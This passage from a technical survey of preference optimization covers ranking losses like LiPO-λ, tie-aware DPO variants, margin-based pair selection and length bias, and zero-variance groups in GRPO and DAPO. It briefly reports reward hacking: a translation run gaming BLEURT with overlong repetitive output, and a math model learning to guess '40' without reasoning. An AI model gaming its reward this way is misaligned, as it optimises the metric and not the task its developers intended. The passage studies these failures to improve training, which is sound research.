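| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Weighted pairs (LiPO-λ) | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Regression, which did so well for reward models, failed badly here, probably because DPO's reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two answers are compared, but not when the loss is a squared error on single answers. That loss is lowest when $\beta \log \rho(y) = \psi$. With the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.05, an average answer with a $\psi$ of 0.5 would have to become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely, and even a poor answer with a $\psi$ of 0.1 would have to become about seven times as likely. The cross-entropy version leaves the probability of an average answer unchanged, and did somewhat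 better.

Plackett-Luce and ordinary DPO both ignore the values of the labels. Three answers with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 look the same to them as three with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ uses the DPO loss but multiplies each pair by

$$\big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\tau$ is the place that the current policy gives an answer in the list. The label factor gives the top pair in the widely spaced list 58 times the weight of the top pair in the close one. The place factor makes a pair in first and second place count about 21 times as much as one in seventh and eighth. Setting either factor to a constant made the results worse, so the gain comes both from recording distances and from concentrating on the best answers.

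Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. For summaries, they chose its answer as the best of three in 40% of cases, the DPO answer in 19% and the Plackett-Luce answer in 16%. The same raters gave the three methods 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 on a five-point scale, so the ratings barely showed a preference that was obvious in the direct choices. For dialogue, the shares were closer, at 27%, 20% and 20%.

These labels all came from a reward model. When the researchers instead trained on people's rankings of three answers, LiPO-λ scored 27.1%, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. That test used only 155 prompts, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about six answers. Most of the losses, including DPO on all pairs, also improved when the list grew beyond two answers. Much of the benefit of rankings may therefore come from having more answers to each prompt, regardless of which loss is used.

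Later work is more favorable to training on whole rankings. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with a method that can learn from rankings, including those that cover only the top few answers. The method consistently beat the alternatives they tested, under two statistical models of how raters choose. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) found that Plackett-Luce recovered the correct order of answers better than pairwise DPO after the same number of training steps. That result measures how well the policy ranks existing answers, not the quality of the answers it writes. Comparing the methods at equal steps may also put DPO at a disadvantage, since it needs many pairs to cover what Plackett-Luce learns from a single ranking.

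A full ranking forces an order on answers that may be equally good, a weakness that plain pairs do not share. If a rater sees no difference between C and D, Plackett-Luce still requires one to come first. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) puts tied answers into groups and compares each answer only with those in strictly worse groups, so the loss never ranks C against D but still places both above A and B.

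## What is lost when ties and close pairs are thrown away?

Developers often remove ties and close pairs before training. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 teams both did so, and for Llama 3 Meta kept only pairs in which annotators had labeled the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". Two later open recipes, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, build pairs from scores. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Tülu 3 team collected answers to 271,000 prompts from several strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The OLMo 2 team did nearly the same. This procedure excludes ties but can keep some close pairs.

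*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that pairs of similar answers are often avoided because their labels can be noisy and expensive. But a tie is also information about how the policy should behave, because the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers should stay the same as in the reference policy. Without the tied pair, nothing in the DPO loss directly preserves that ratio, and training on other pairs can change it by any amount.

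### Two models with room for a tie

The Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities only for a win and a loss. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$, on the grounds that a judge whose senses are not sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. If $d$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, their model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(y_1 \sim y_2) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

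where $\sim$ stands for a tie. This is the same as ordinal regression with three grades and thresholds at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.

Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. He wanted the odds of a win against a loss to stay at $e^d$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. This leads to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(y_1 \sim y_2) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

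where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO, with $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. At a margin of 1, Rao-Kupper then gives 48% wins, 42% ties and 11% losses, and Davidson gives 39%, 47% and 14%. At a margin of 3, the chance of a tie falls to 11% and 30%.

The two kinds of label push the margin in different ways. For a tied pair, the push under Rao-Kupper is

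$$\sigma(\alpha - d) - \sigma(\alpha + d)$$

This push is zero when the margin is zero and otherwise opposite in sign to the margin, so it always moves the margin back toward zero. The table compares the pushes at three margins.

| Pair and loss | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Clear pair, Rao-Kupper | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Clear pair, Davidson | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
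| Tied pair, Rao-Kupper | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| Tied pair, Davidson | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

Ordinary DPO does not define a loss for ties. To include a tied pair, a developer has to label one response the winner, and the pair then gets the full push of 0.50 in an arbitrary direction.

### Adding ties to translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation from Chinese and French into English, and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. The best and worst versions became the clear pair. The two non-identical versions with the closest scores became the tied pair, so half the training pairs were ties.

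The summarization experiment started from human preferences. A 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on all the pairs, and the pair with the smallest margin for each post was then treated as a tie, which made 15% of the pairs ties. A reward model compared the finished policies' summaries with 256 written by people.

The table gives each method's best result and the lowest KL divergence at which the method reached it. It leaves out one Chinese run that went badly wrong.

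| Training | Chinese, BLEURT | KL | Summaries, win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered its best score on both tasks, which supports the usual practice of dropping them. On the Chinese task, the tie-aware versions of DPO matched DPO trained only on clear pairs while moving less than half as far from the reference policy. On summaries, their advantage appears only when the policy stays close to the reference. At a KL divergence of about 12.5, both tie-aware versions won about 68% of comparisons, while DPO trained on clear pairs won 64% at a KL of 10 and 63% at 27. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points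 because the test used 256 summaries, and Chen and colleagues used one random seed throughout.

The French translation results give little support to the tie-aware methods. DPO trained only on clear pairs reached 76.5 at a KL of 10.7, ordinary DPO trained with ties included reached 76.4 at 8.5, and Davidson reached 76.6 at 10.3. Rao-Kupper also reached 76.6, but its translations were 20% longer than the references.

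Staying close to the reference policy matters because BLEURT can easily give bad translations high scores. The run left out of the table trained on clear Chinese pairs with a weak KL penalty. It got the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, by producing repetitive translations three times as long as the references, and its KL divergence was 174. Tie-aware training reduced this danger but did not remove it. One Davidson run in French produced translations more than four times too long.

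Chen and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair of summaries. Ordinary DPO won 58.6% of comparisons with the original labels and 60.9% with the swapped ones, so the labels on these pairs contained little useful information about which summary was better. The pairs were helpful once the loss treated them as ties. With the same $\beta$, the Rao-Kupper version won 68.0% of comparisons and the Davidson version won 68.8%.

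### Strong preferences between equals

The effect of dropping ties is clearest in the margins on new translations. Chen and colleagues built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs from Chinese sentences not used in training. The table gives the average margin in favor of the higher-scoring translation, plus or minus the standard deviation.

| Training | Clear pairs, β = 0.1 | Tied pairs, β = 0.1 | Clear pairs, β = 1 | Tied pairs, β = 1 |
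|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 10.0 ± 11.1 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 2.5 ± 3.3 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 3.0 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| Davidson, ties added | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 4.9 ± 6.3 | 0.0 ± 2.4 |

After DPO on clear pairs, the average margin on tied pairs is close to zero only because large preferences in opposite directions cancel out. A margin of 3 means 95% confidence that one response is better. If the margins follow a normal distribution, 70% to 82% of tied pairs have a margin larger than 3 in one direction or the other, compared with 2% to 8% for the Rao-Kupper version of DPO.

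These are strong preferences in the policy itself. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log ratio of the two translations' probabilities, so at $\beta = 1$ a margin of 7.9 means that training has multiplied the probability ratio of two equally good translations by about 2,700. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same margin would mean multiplying it by $e^{79}$.

Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrinks all the margins, including those on clear pairs. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average margin on clear pairs is about 0.6 times the spread of margins on tied pairs when training excludes ties, and 0.5 times when it includes them. For the tie-aware versions, it is more than twice the spread. Chen and colleagues also used the margins to sort the new pairs into clear and tied. With the Rao-Kupper formula and the same $\beta$, accuracy was 60.1% after DPO on clear pairs only, 67.0% after ordinary DPO with ties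 and 73.1% after the Rao-Kupper version. Both gains came from recognizing more ties, since accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 72.0% and 74.5%, respectively.

The ties in these experiments came from automatic scores, and two translations with the same BLEURT score can still differ in ways a person would notice. HelpSteer3-Preference published pairs on which human judgments average to zero, so researchers could repeat the test with ties from people. In related work, *Beyond Pairs* avoids ordering tied answers in rankings, and tied samples reduced overconfidence in reward models.

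### Extreme pairs and length

Keeping only pairs with a large gap requires a score, and any bias in the score affects which pairs survive. Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

$$S = Q + \tfrac{1}{2}L$$

where $Q$ is quality and $L$ is length, both independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has a variance of 1.25. For normal variables, the expected quality at a given score is the covariance of quality and score, divided by the variance of the score, times the score:

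$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \frac{1}{1.25}\,S = 0.8\,S, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L \mid S] = \frac{0.5}{1.25}\,S = 0.4\,S$$

A pair with a score gap of $g$ therefore has an average quality gap of $0.8g$ and an average length gap of $0.4g$. The table shows what happens if a developer pairs the highest-scoring of $n$ answers with the lowest-scoring.

| Answers per prompt | Score gap | Quality gap | Length gap |
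|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 6.14 | 4.91 | 2.46 |

Both gaps grow about fivefold from the first row to the last, but the quality gap is twice the length gap in every row, so choosing extreme pairs doesn't increase the data's bias toward length relative to quality.

It does make the policy move further in both directions. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO acts as if the reward were $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. Take the chosen answer as the best of one batch of $n$ and the rejected answer as the worst of another, both from the reference policy. If $F(S)$ is the share of answers that score below $S$, this reward becomes

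$$\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l} = (n-1)\log\frac{F(S)}{1-F(S)}$$

The reward depends on quality and length only through the score, so one unit of quality still counts as much as two units of length. But going from 5 answers to 200 multiplies the reward by 199/4, or about 50, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 50. Although training normally stops well before the optimum, the formula suggests why a large batch can lead a policy to exploit a biased score even when the bias stays the same.

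### When selection does change the mix

The constant ratio depends on the bias being linear. Suppose instead that one answer in a hundred contains a trick that earns 5 extra points. The best of 5 answers contains the trick about 5% of the time, and the best of 200 about 86%. Likewise, if one answer in a hundred is gibberish with a very low score, it will be the rejected answer in 5% of pairs from batches of 5 and 87% of pairs from batches of 200. With batches of 200, most of the training then teaches the policy to avoid gibberish, which it rarely produces anyway.

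Random error in the score shrinks the average quality and length gaps by the same factor, but it also puts many close pairs in the wrong order. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score above, the chosen answer has higher quality in 58% of pairs with a score gap of 0.5 and in 90% of pairs with a gap of 3. It is longer in 53% and 69% of those pairs, respectively. Both percentages rise with the score gap, but the one for quality rises more because quality has more influence on the score.

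Prompts also differ in how much the quality of their answers varies. Suppose the standard deviation of quality is 1 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, while length varies equally on both. If a developer draws two answers per prompt and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 2, they keep 21% of the pairs from the first group and 0.9% from the second. The second group shrinks from half the data to 4%, and the dataset loses most of its examples of subtle differences in quality.

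Keeping the best and worst answer for every prompt avoids losing prompts, but where quality barely varies, the score mostly measures length, and the average length gap is 12.5 times the quality gap. A fixed threshold would drop these prompts, whereas best-against-worst selection keeps them and trains the policy mostly on differences in length.

### Experiments with large margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Less is More* (2025) for keeping pairs with large margins, because label errors make a model underestimate the true gaps. If a true margin of 2 gives the better answer an 88% win rate and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the observed rate falls to 73%, which implies a margin of only 1. Errors rarely reverse a pair with a large margin. Selecting for large margins also favors pairs whose errors exaggerate the gap, which offsets the underestimation.

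They selected 2,000 pairs in different ways from three data sets and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each selection. One margin came from a Skywork reward model. The other came from a small model trained with DPO, using $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its score. A negative margin means that the rejected response scored well above the chosen one. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4.

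| Selected pairs | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Skywork margin, largest | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Skywork margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Skywork margin, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| DPO margin, largest | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| DPO margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| DPO margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
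| Both margins combined, largest | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full data set | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on close pairs did 3 to 10 points worse than training on random ones. Pairs with strongly negative margins did 14 to 57 points worse, so much of the benefit of filtering probably comes from removing wrong labels rather than close pairs. On summaries, the full data set also did worse than a random sample from it, so a small selection can outperform the full set for reasons other than its margins.

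The two scorers often disagreed about which pairs were close. A pair with a large DPO margin could have a strongly negative Skywork margin, and on summaries the largest DPO margins did worse than margins near zero. Deng and colleagues therefore turn each margin into a probability that the label is correct and combine the two:

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both scorers give 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5, and the pair is unlikely to be selected.

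With 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data, this method beat training on the full data set on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings with 8-billion-parameter models. Its raw win rate was 3.6 to 4.0 points higher. After the benchmark's correction for length, the gain was 4.1 points in one setting but only 1.4 to 2.2 in the other three. Longer answers may therefore explain much of the gain in those three, as the length calculation would predict.

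Similar pairs also did better in these tests than their reputation suggests. To represent the view that hard pairs teach more, Deng and colleagues included a selection of pairs whose two answers had nearly the same semantic overlap with the prompt. After the length correction, this selection beat a random one in three of the four settings, and on one data set it beat the full data by 2.6 points. But two answers that overlap equally with the prompt can still differ in quality, so this is weaker evidence about pairs with close scores.

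Deng and colleagues report that when pairs are built from the policy's own answers, the ambiguous ones usually belong to low-quality prompts. If so, dropping those prompts entirely may lose little of value. The loss would be larger for a set of carefully written expert questions on which good answers differ only in detail.

### How bad should the rejected answer be?

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested training on pairs made of the best and worst answers to each prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 45.2% with 5 answers per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Using more answers made the chosen answer better and widened the gap between it and the rejected one, but the policy got worse above 20 answers.

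They then varied the two answers separately, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. The table gives length-corrected win rates with 400 answers per prompt.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
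| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Pairs with very small score gaps did badly, though even the worst pairing in the table improved on the original model's 23.8%. When the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one, results were nearly the same whether the rejected answer was average or two standard deviations below average. Using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one was clearly worse. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to outliers, because these pairs gave the lowest training loss but a worse policy. Rare gibberish at the bottom of the scale would have the same effect.

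The proposed remedy is to use the worst of 5 answers as the rejected answer and the best of up to 200 as the chosen one. With this method, results mostly improved as the number of answers grew. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is well within the range that worked.

Researchers still disagree about which answer in a pair matters more. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. They argue that a wide gap between the two helps mainly because the chosen answer tends to be better when the gap is wide. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate the update, because the logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward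 Gap* (2025) selects pairs by difficulty.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) offers a theoretical answer for the case where the chosen answers come from the reference policy. To reach a target policy $\pi^*$, DPO needs rejected answers from

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

For the four answers about the sky, with true quality as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the chosen answer would be A in 40% of pairs, B in 30%, C in 20% and D in 10%. The rejected answer would be A in 74%, B in 20%, C in 5% and D in 1%. Some of these pairs are ties, and some prefer A to D. The sizes of the gaps come from how often each answer wins and loses, so a filter that removes every contradiction also removes this information. With a smaller $\beta$, the ideal rejected answers look even more like the chosen ones.

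### Small gaps can be enough

A model can learn a lot from a close pair if the pair's label is right. Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. They used DPO to train it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three such sections and the rejected answer had two. The trained model averaged 81.1 sections per answer and turned almost every word into a heading. When the labels were reversed, it averaged 1.1. Training on pairs in which both answers had three sections left the average nearly unchanged, at 6.1.

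A difference of one section was enough because it was in the same direction in every pair. The experiment also shows the danger of recording only the order of the answers. Neither answer in a pair had more than three sections, yet DPO kept pushing the policy toward more sections because its loss has no term for how much better three is than two.

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen models of seven sizes, always labeling the larger model's answer as preferred, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of the 21 combinations. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap between the paired models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. When the average gap was small, the smaller model also wrote the better answer more often, so wrong labels could explain part of the rise.

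The best data set paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training on it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the Tülu 3 data, even though Tülu's chosen answers were better. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so this amount of label noise did little harm. These results also conflict with Pan and colleagues' claim that the chosen answer matters most. In Geng's experiments, improving the chosen answers helped little once they were about as good as the trained model's own.

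A positive gap between the chosen and rejected answers did not always improve the policy. Pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse. Both answers became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy unlearned good behavior because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

### What reward models learn from easy pairs

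A reward model may also learn less from pairs with large gaps than its training loss suggests. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of the same data. For each pair, they compared the probability of a correct prediction with and without the pair in the training data. A large difference means the model memorized the pair.

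Verhoeven and colleagues used two data sets without ties. In PRISM, people scored answers from 1 to 100, and in Community Alignment, they picked the best of four. On both, training helped most on pairs with a large human preference gap. In PRISM, the size of the gap was about three times as important for predicting accuracy on training pairs as on unseen pairs, and in Community Alignment, it was about twice as important. The researchers call this a misallocation, because a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and save memorization for difficult ones. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages the opposite, since it keeps falling as the margin on an easy pair grows.

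For PRISM, the training loss required larger margins on pairs with larger human gaps, which could produce some of this effect. Meta saw a similar trade-off in Llama 2, where the margin made the reward model better on clearly different answers but worse on similar ones. The Community Alignment result does not have this weakness. The models were small (1 billion parameters, with a check at 3 billion) and were trained for three passes, although one pass gave the best accuracy on new pairs. The results are also correlations, so they don't prove that large gaps cause memorization.

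The reward models also relied too much on length. On unseen pairs they tended to favor the longer answer, and when the chosen answer was short, they often ranked the pair correctly only after training on it. If a developer uses such a model to filter human preferences, the filter can add a length bias that the raters did not have. Suppose raters always choose the better answer, and quality $Q$ and length $L$ are independent, so the better answer is longer in half the pairs. If the developer keeps only pairs in which the score $Q + \tfrac{1}{2}L$ favors the chosen answer by more than 2, the filter keeps about 33% of the pairs with a longer chosen answer but only 8% of those with a shorter one. The chosen answer is then longer in 80% of the training data.

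## What happens when every sampled answer gets the same score?

Developers who build preference pairs can decide whether to keep ties. They have no such choice with GRPO, because its formula gives every answer an advantage of zero when all the answers to a prompt get the same score. Researchers call such a set of answers a zero-variance group.

Leaving aside the KL penalty and the limits on update size, GRPO moves the policy's parameters in the direction

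$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ points toward parameters that make answer $y_i$ more likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, that reward is also the group's mean, so every $r_i - \text{mean}$ is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is zero too, so developers add a small constant to it or set the advantages to zero directly to avoid dividing by zero. Either way, $g$ is zero and the policy doesn't change, whether all eight answers are perfect or all eight are useless.

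### How often do eight answers agree?

If each answer passes independently with probability $p$, all $G$ answers agree with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The last column of the table adds up the absolute advantages in a group of eight, averaged over all groups, including the uniform ones. It measures how strongly a prompt influences the policy update.

| Success rate | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 | Average push from a group of 8 |
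|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 6.9 |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 6.2 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 3.1 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 0.39 |

A prompt that the policy gets right half the time affects its training about 18 times as strongly as one it gets right 99% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy therefore learns mainly from prompts it gets right only some of the time.

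The pass mark determines which prompts give every sampled answer the same score. In the example about the sky, training with a pass mark at quality 2 led to a policy that gives C or D 90% of the time. With that policy, all the answers get the same score in 43% of groups, and the other groups only train the policy away from A and B. If only D passed, far more groups would contain both passing and failing answers.

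More score levels help only if the answers' scores are spread across them. The judge in the earlier example gives 80% of answers a 4, 10% a 3 and 10% a 5. If those shares hold for a single prompt, eight sampled answers all get the same score 17% of the time, far more often than with pass/fail grading that half the answers pass.

Uniform groups are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so just over half gave uniform groups. During training on randomly chosen problems, the share of uniform groups fell only from 62% with four answers per problem to 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Most of these problems had success rates so close to 0% or 100% that even 32 answers usually got the same score.

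The share can also grow as the policy improves. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers per problem. Zero-variance groups appeared in 53.6% of steps early in the run and 61.8% late.

### Discarding uniform groups and refilling the batch

Groups whose answers all get the same score waste computation and make the update noisier, because fewer problems contribute to it. *DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling. The system generates 16 answers to each problem, drops the problems where all are right or all are wrong, and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full.

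The developers added their changes to GRPO one at a time and tested a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Four changes to the handling of long answers and the size of updates raised accuracy from 30% to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, although its size may depend on the order of the changes, and the test has only 30 problems. Dynamic sampling required more answers per update but fewer updates, so the model reached the same accuracy sooner.

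Other experiments found smaller gains and a clearer drawback. Koyluoglu compared several ways of choosing problems, tuning the learning rate for each. His own method sorts problems into sets by how often the untrained model solved them, then favors the sets whose rewards currently vary most. It chooses them before generating any answers.

| Choice of problems | Accuracy | Uniform groups used in training | Answers generated per step |
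|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Unsolved and always-solved problems removed once, before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Koyluoglu's curriculum | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Each figure averages two runs, and a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the last two methods are effectively tied. Dynamic sampling generated more than twice as many answers as the curriculum did during training. But the curriculum first needs eight answers to every problem in the pool, or 303,760 answers, which is 19 times as many as its training run generated. It saves computation only if developers reuse those results over many runs.

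*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that initial computation. It trains a small text classifier alongside the policy to predict the policy's success rate from the wording of a problem, and skips problems with a predicted rate below 20% or above 80%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO averaged 37.9% on five benchmarks and used 528 GPU hours. DAPO reached 39.8% with 905 hours, and the classifier reached 39.4% with 530. Combining the classifier with DAPO's other changes gave 40.3%, also with 530 hours. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training data.

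Removing uniform groups may not be the main reason these methods improve accuracy. Koyluoglu tested ten ways of dividing the batch between more problems and more answers per problem. The share of uniform groups that his method removed had no correlation with its gain in accuracy, though with ten data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.63 to 0.63. The mix of difficulties within each batch predicted the gain much better, but when he increased that mix, accuracy rose much less than predicted.

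### The skew toward middling difficulty

Both filtering and the GRPO formula steer training toward problems that the policy already solves some of the time. In Koyluoglu's experiments, this made the policy more reliable without increasing the share of problems it could solve at least once. Averaged over the ten batch designs, his curriculum raised the share of problems solved in all 16 attempts to 15.1%, compared with 14.2% for random selection. The share solved at least once was 75.0%, compared with 75.5%. The untrained model had already solved most of the newly mastered problems 12 to 15 times out of 16.

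*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on only the hard problems. The researchers sorted MATH problems by whether the untrained model solved them at least once in eight attempts. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.9% | 36.1% | 21.3% |
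| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | 20.8% |
| Solved at least once | 38.1% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| Never solved | 31.9% | 35.5% | 19.7% |

Dropping the unsolved problems helped only slightly, and the smallest model's whole gain came from one extra AIME problem. Training on the unsolved problems alone was much worse and sometimes did harm. A problem that the model failed eight times may still have a success rate of a few percent, and its rare passes may be lucky guesses. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is 2.47 and each failed answer's is −0.35, so training strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

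One such problem was a geometry question on which answering "40" with no reasoning earned full reward. Within 58 steps of training on it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on a test set of 500 MATH problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. A correct guess earned the same reward as a correct derivation, and GRPO then made guessing more likely.

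### Prompts that stay uniform over 512 samples

When every answer in a group gets the same score, the reward has no effect on the update, but the KL penalty still can. The same researchers collected 190 MATH problems on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong over 512 samples. Even a problem the model solves 99% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of being included. When they trained on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

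The KL penalty has no effect at the very start of training, because the policy still matches the reference policy. In an ordinary run, other prompts then move the policy away from the reference, and the penalty on prompts whose answers all got the same score pulls it back. DAPO has no KL penalty, so without filtering, these prompts would take up space in the batch and contribute nothing to the gradient.

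Some researchers try to learn from groups with identical scores instead of discarding them. Yu and colleagues describe RL-ZVP, which computes advantages from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was at each token. Yu and colleagues' own method compares each token's probability under the policy and the reference policy. It reinforces the tokens on which the policy has become more confident if all the answers are right, and penalizes those tokens if all the answers are wrong.

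These methods restore the difference between eight right answers and eight wrong ones, which GRPO loses when it subtracts the mean. They cannot identify which of the eight was best, because all eight got the same reward. They rely instead on the assumption that uncertainty or growing confidence marks the tokens that matter. This is risky when every answer in the group is wrong, because penalizing a wrong answer will often penalize correct steps within it. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check individual steps, 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers were correct.

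### How division by the standard deviation erases size

A group just short of uniform gets the opposite treatment. Suppose a judge gives seven answers an 8 and one answer a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the top answer's advantage is

$$\frac{9 - 8.125}{0.331} = 2.65$$

Now suppose it gives seven answers a 1 and one answer a 10. The mean is 2.125, the standard deviation is 2.98, and the top answer's advantage is again 2.65. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and is used in the other examples, both advantages are 2.47.) When one answer in a group of eight scores above seven equal ones, the size of the gap doesn't affect the advantages.

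For pass-or-fail rewards, the division also changes what training maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify GRPO's objective as the arcsine of the square root of the success rate. The derivation is short. Without the division, the average update for a prompt follows the gradient of $p$. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division turns the update into

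$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

Under this objective, raising a success rate from 89% to 99%, or from 1% to 11%, counts 2.4 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

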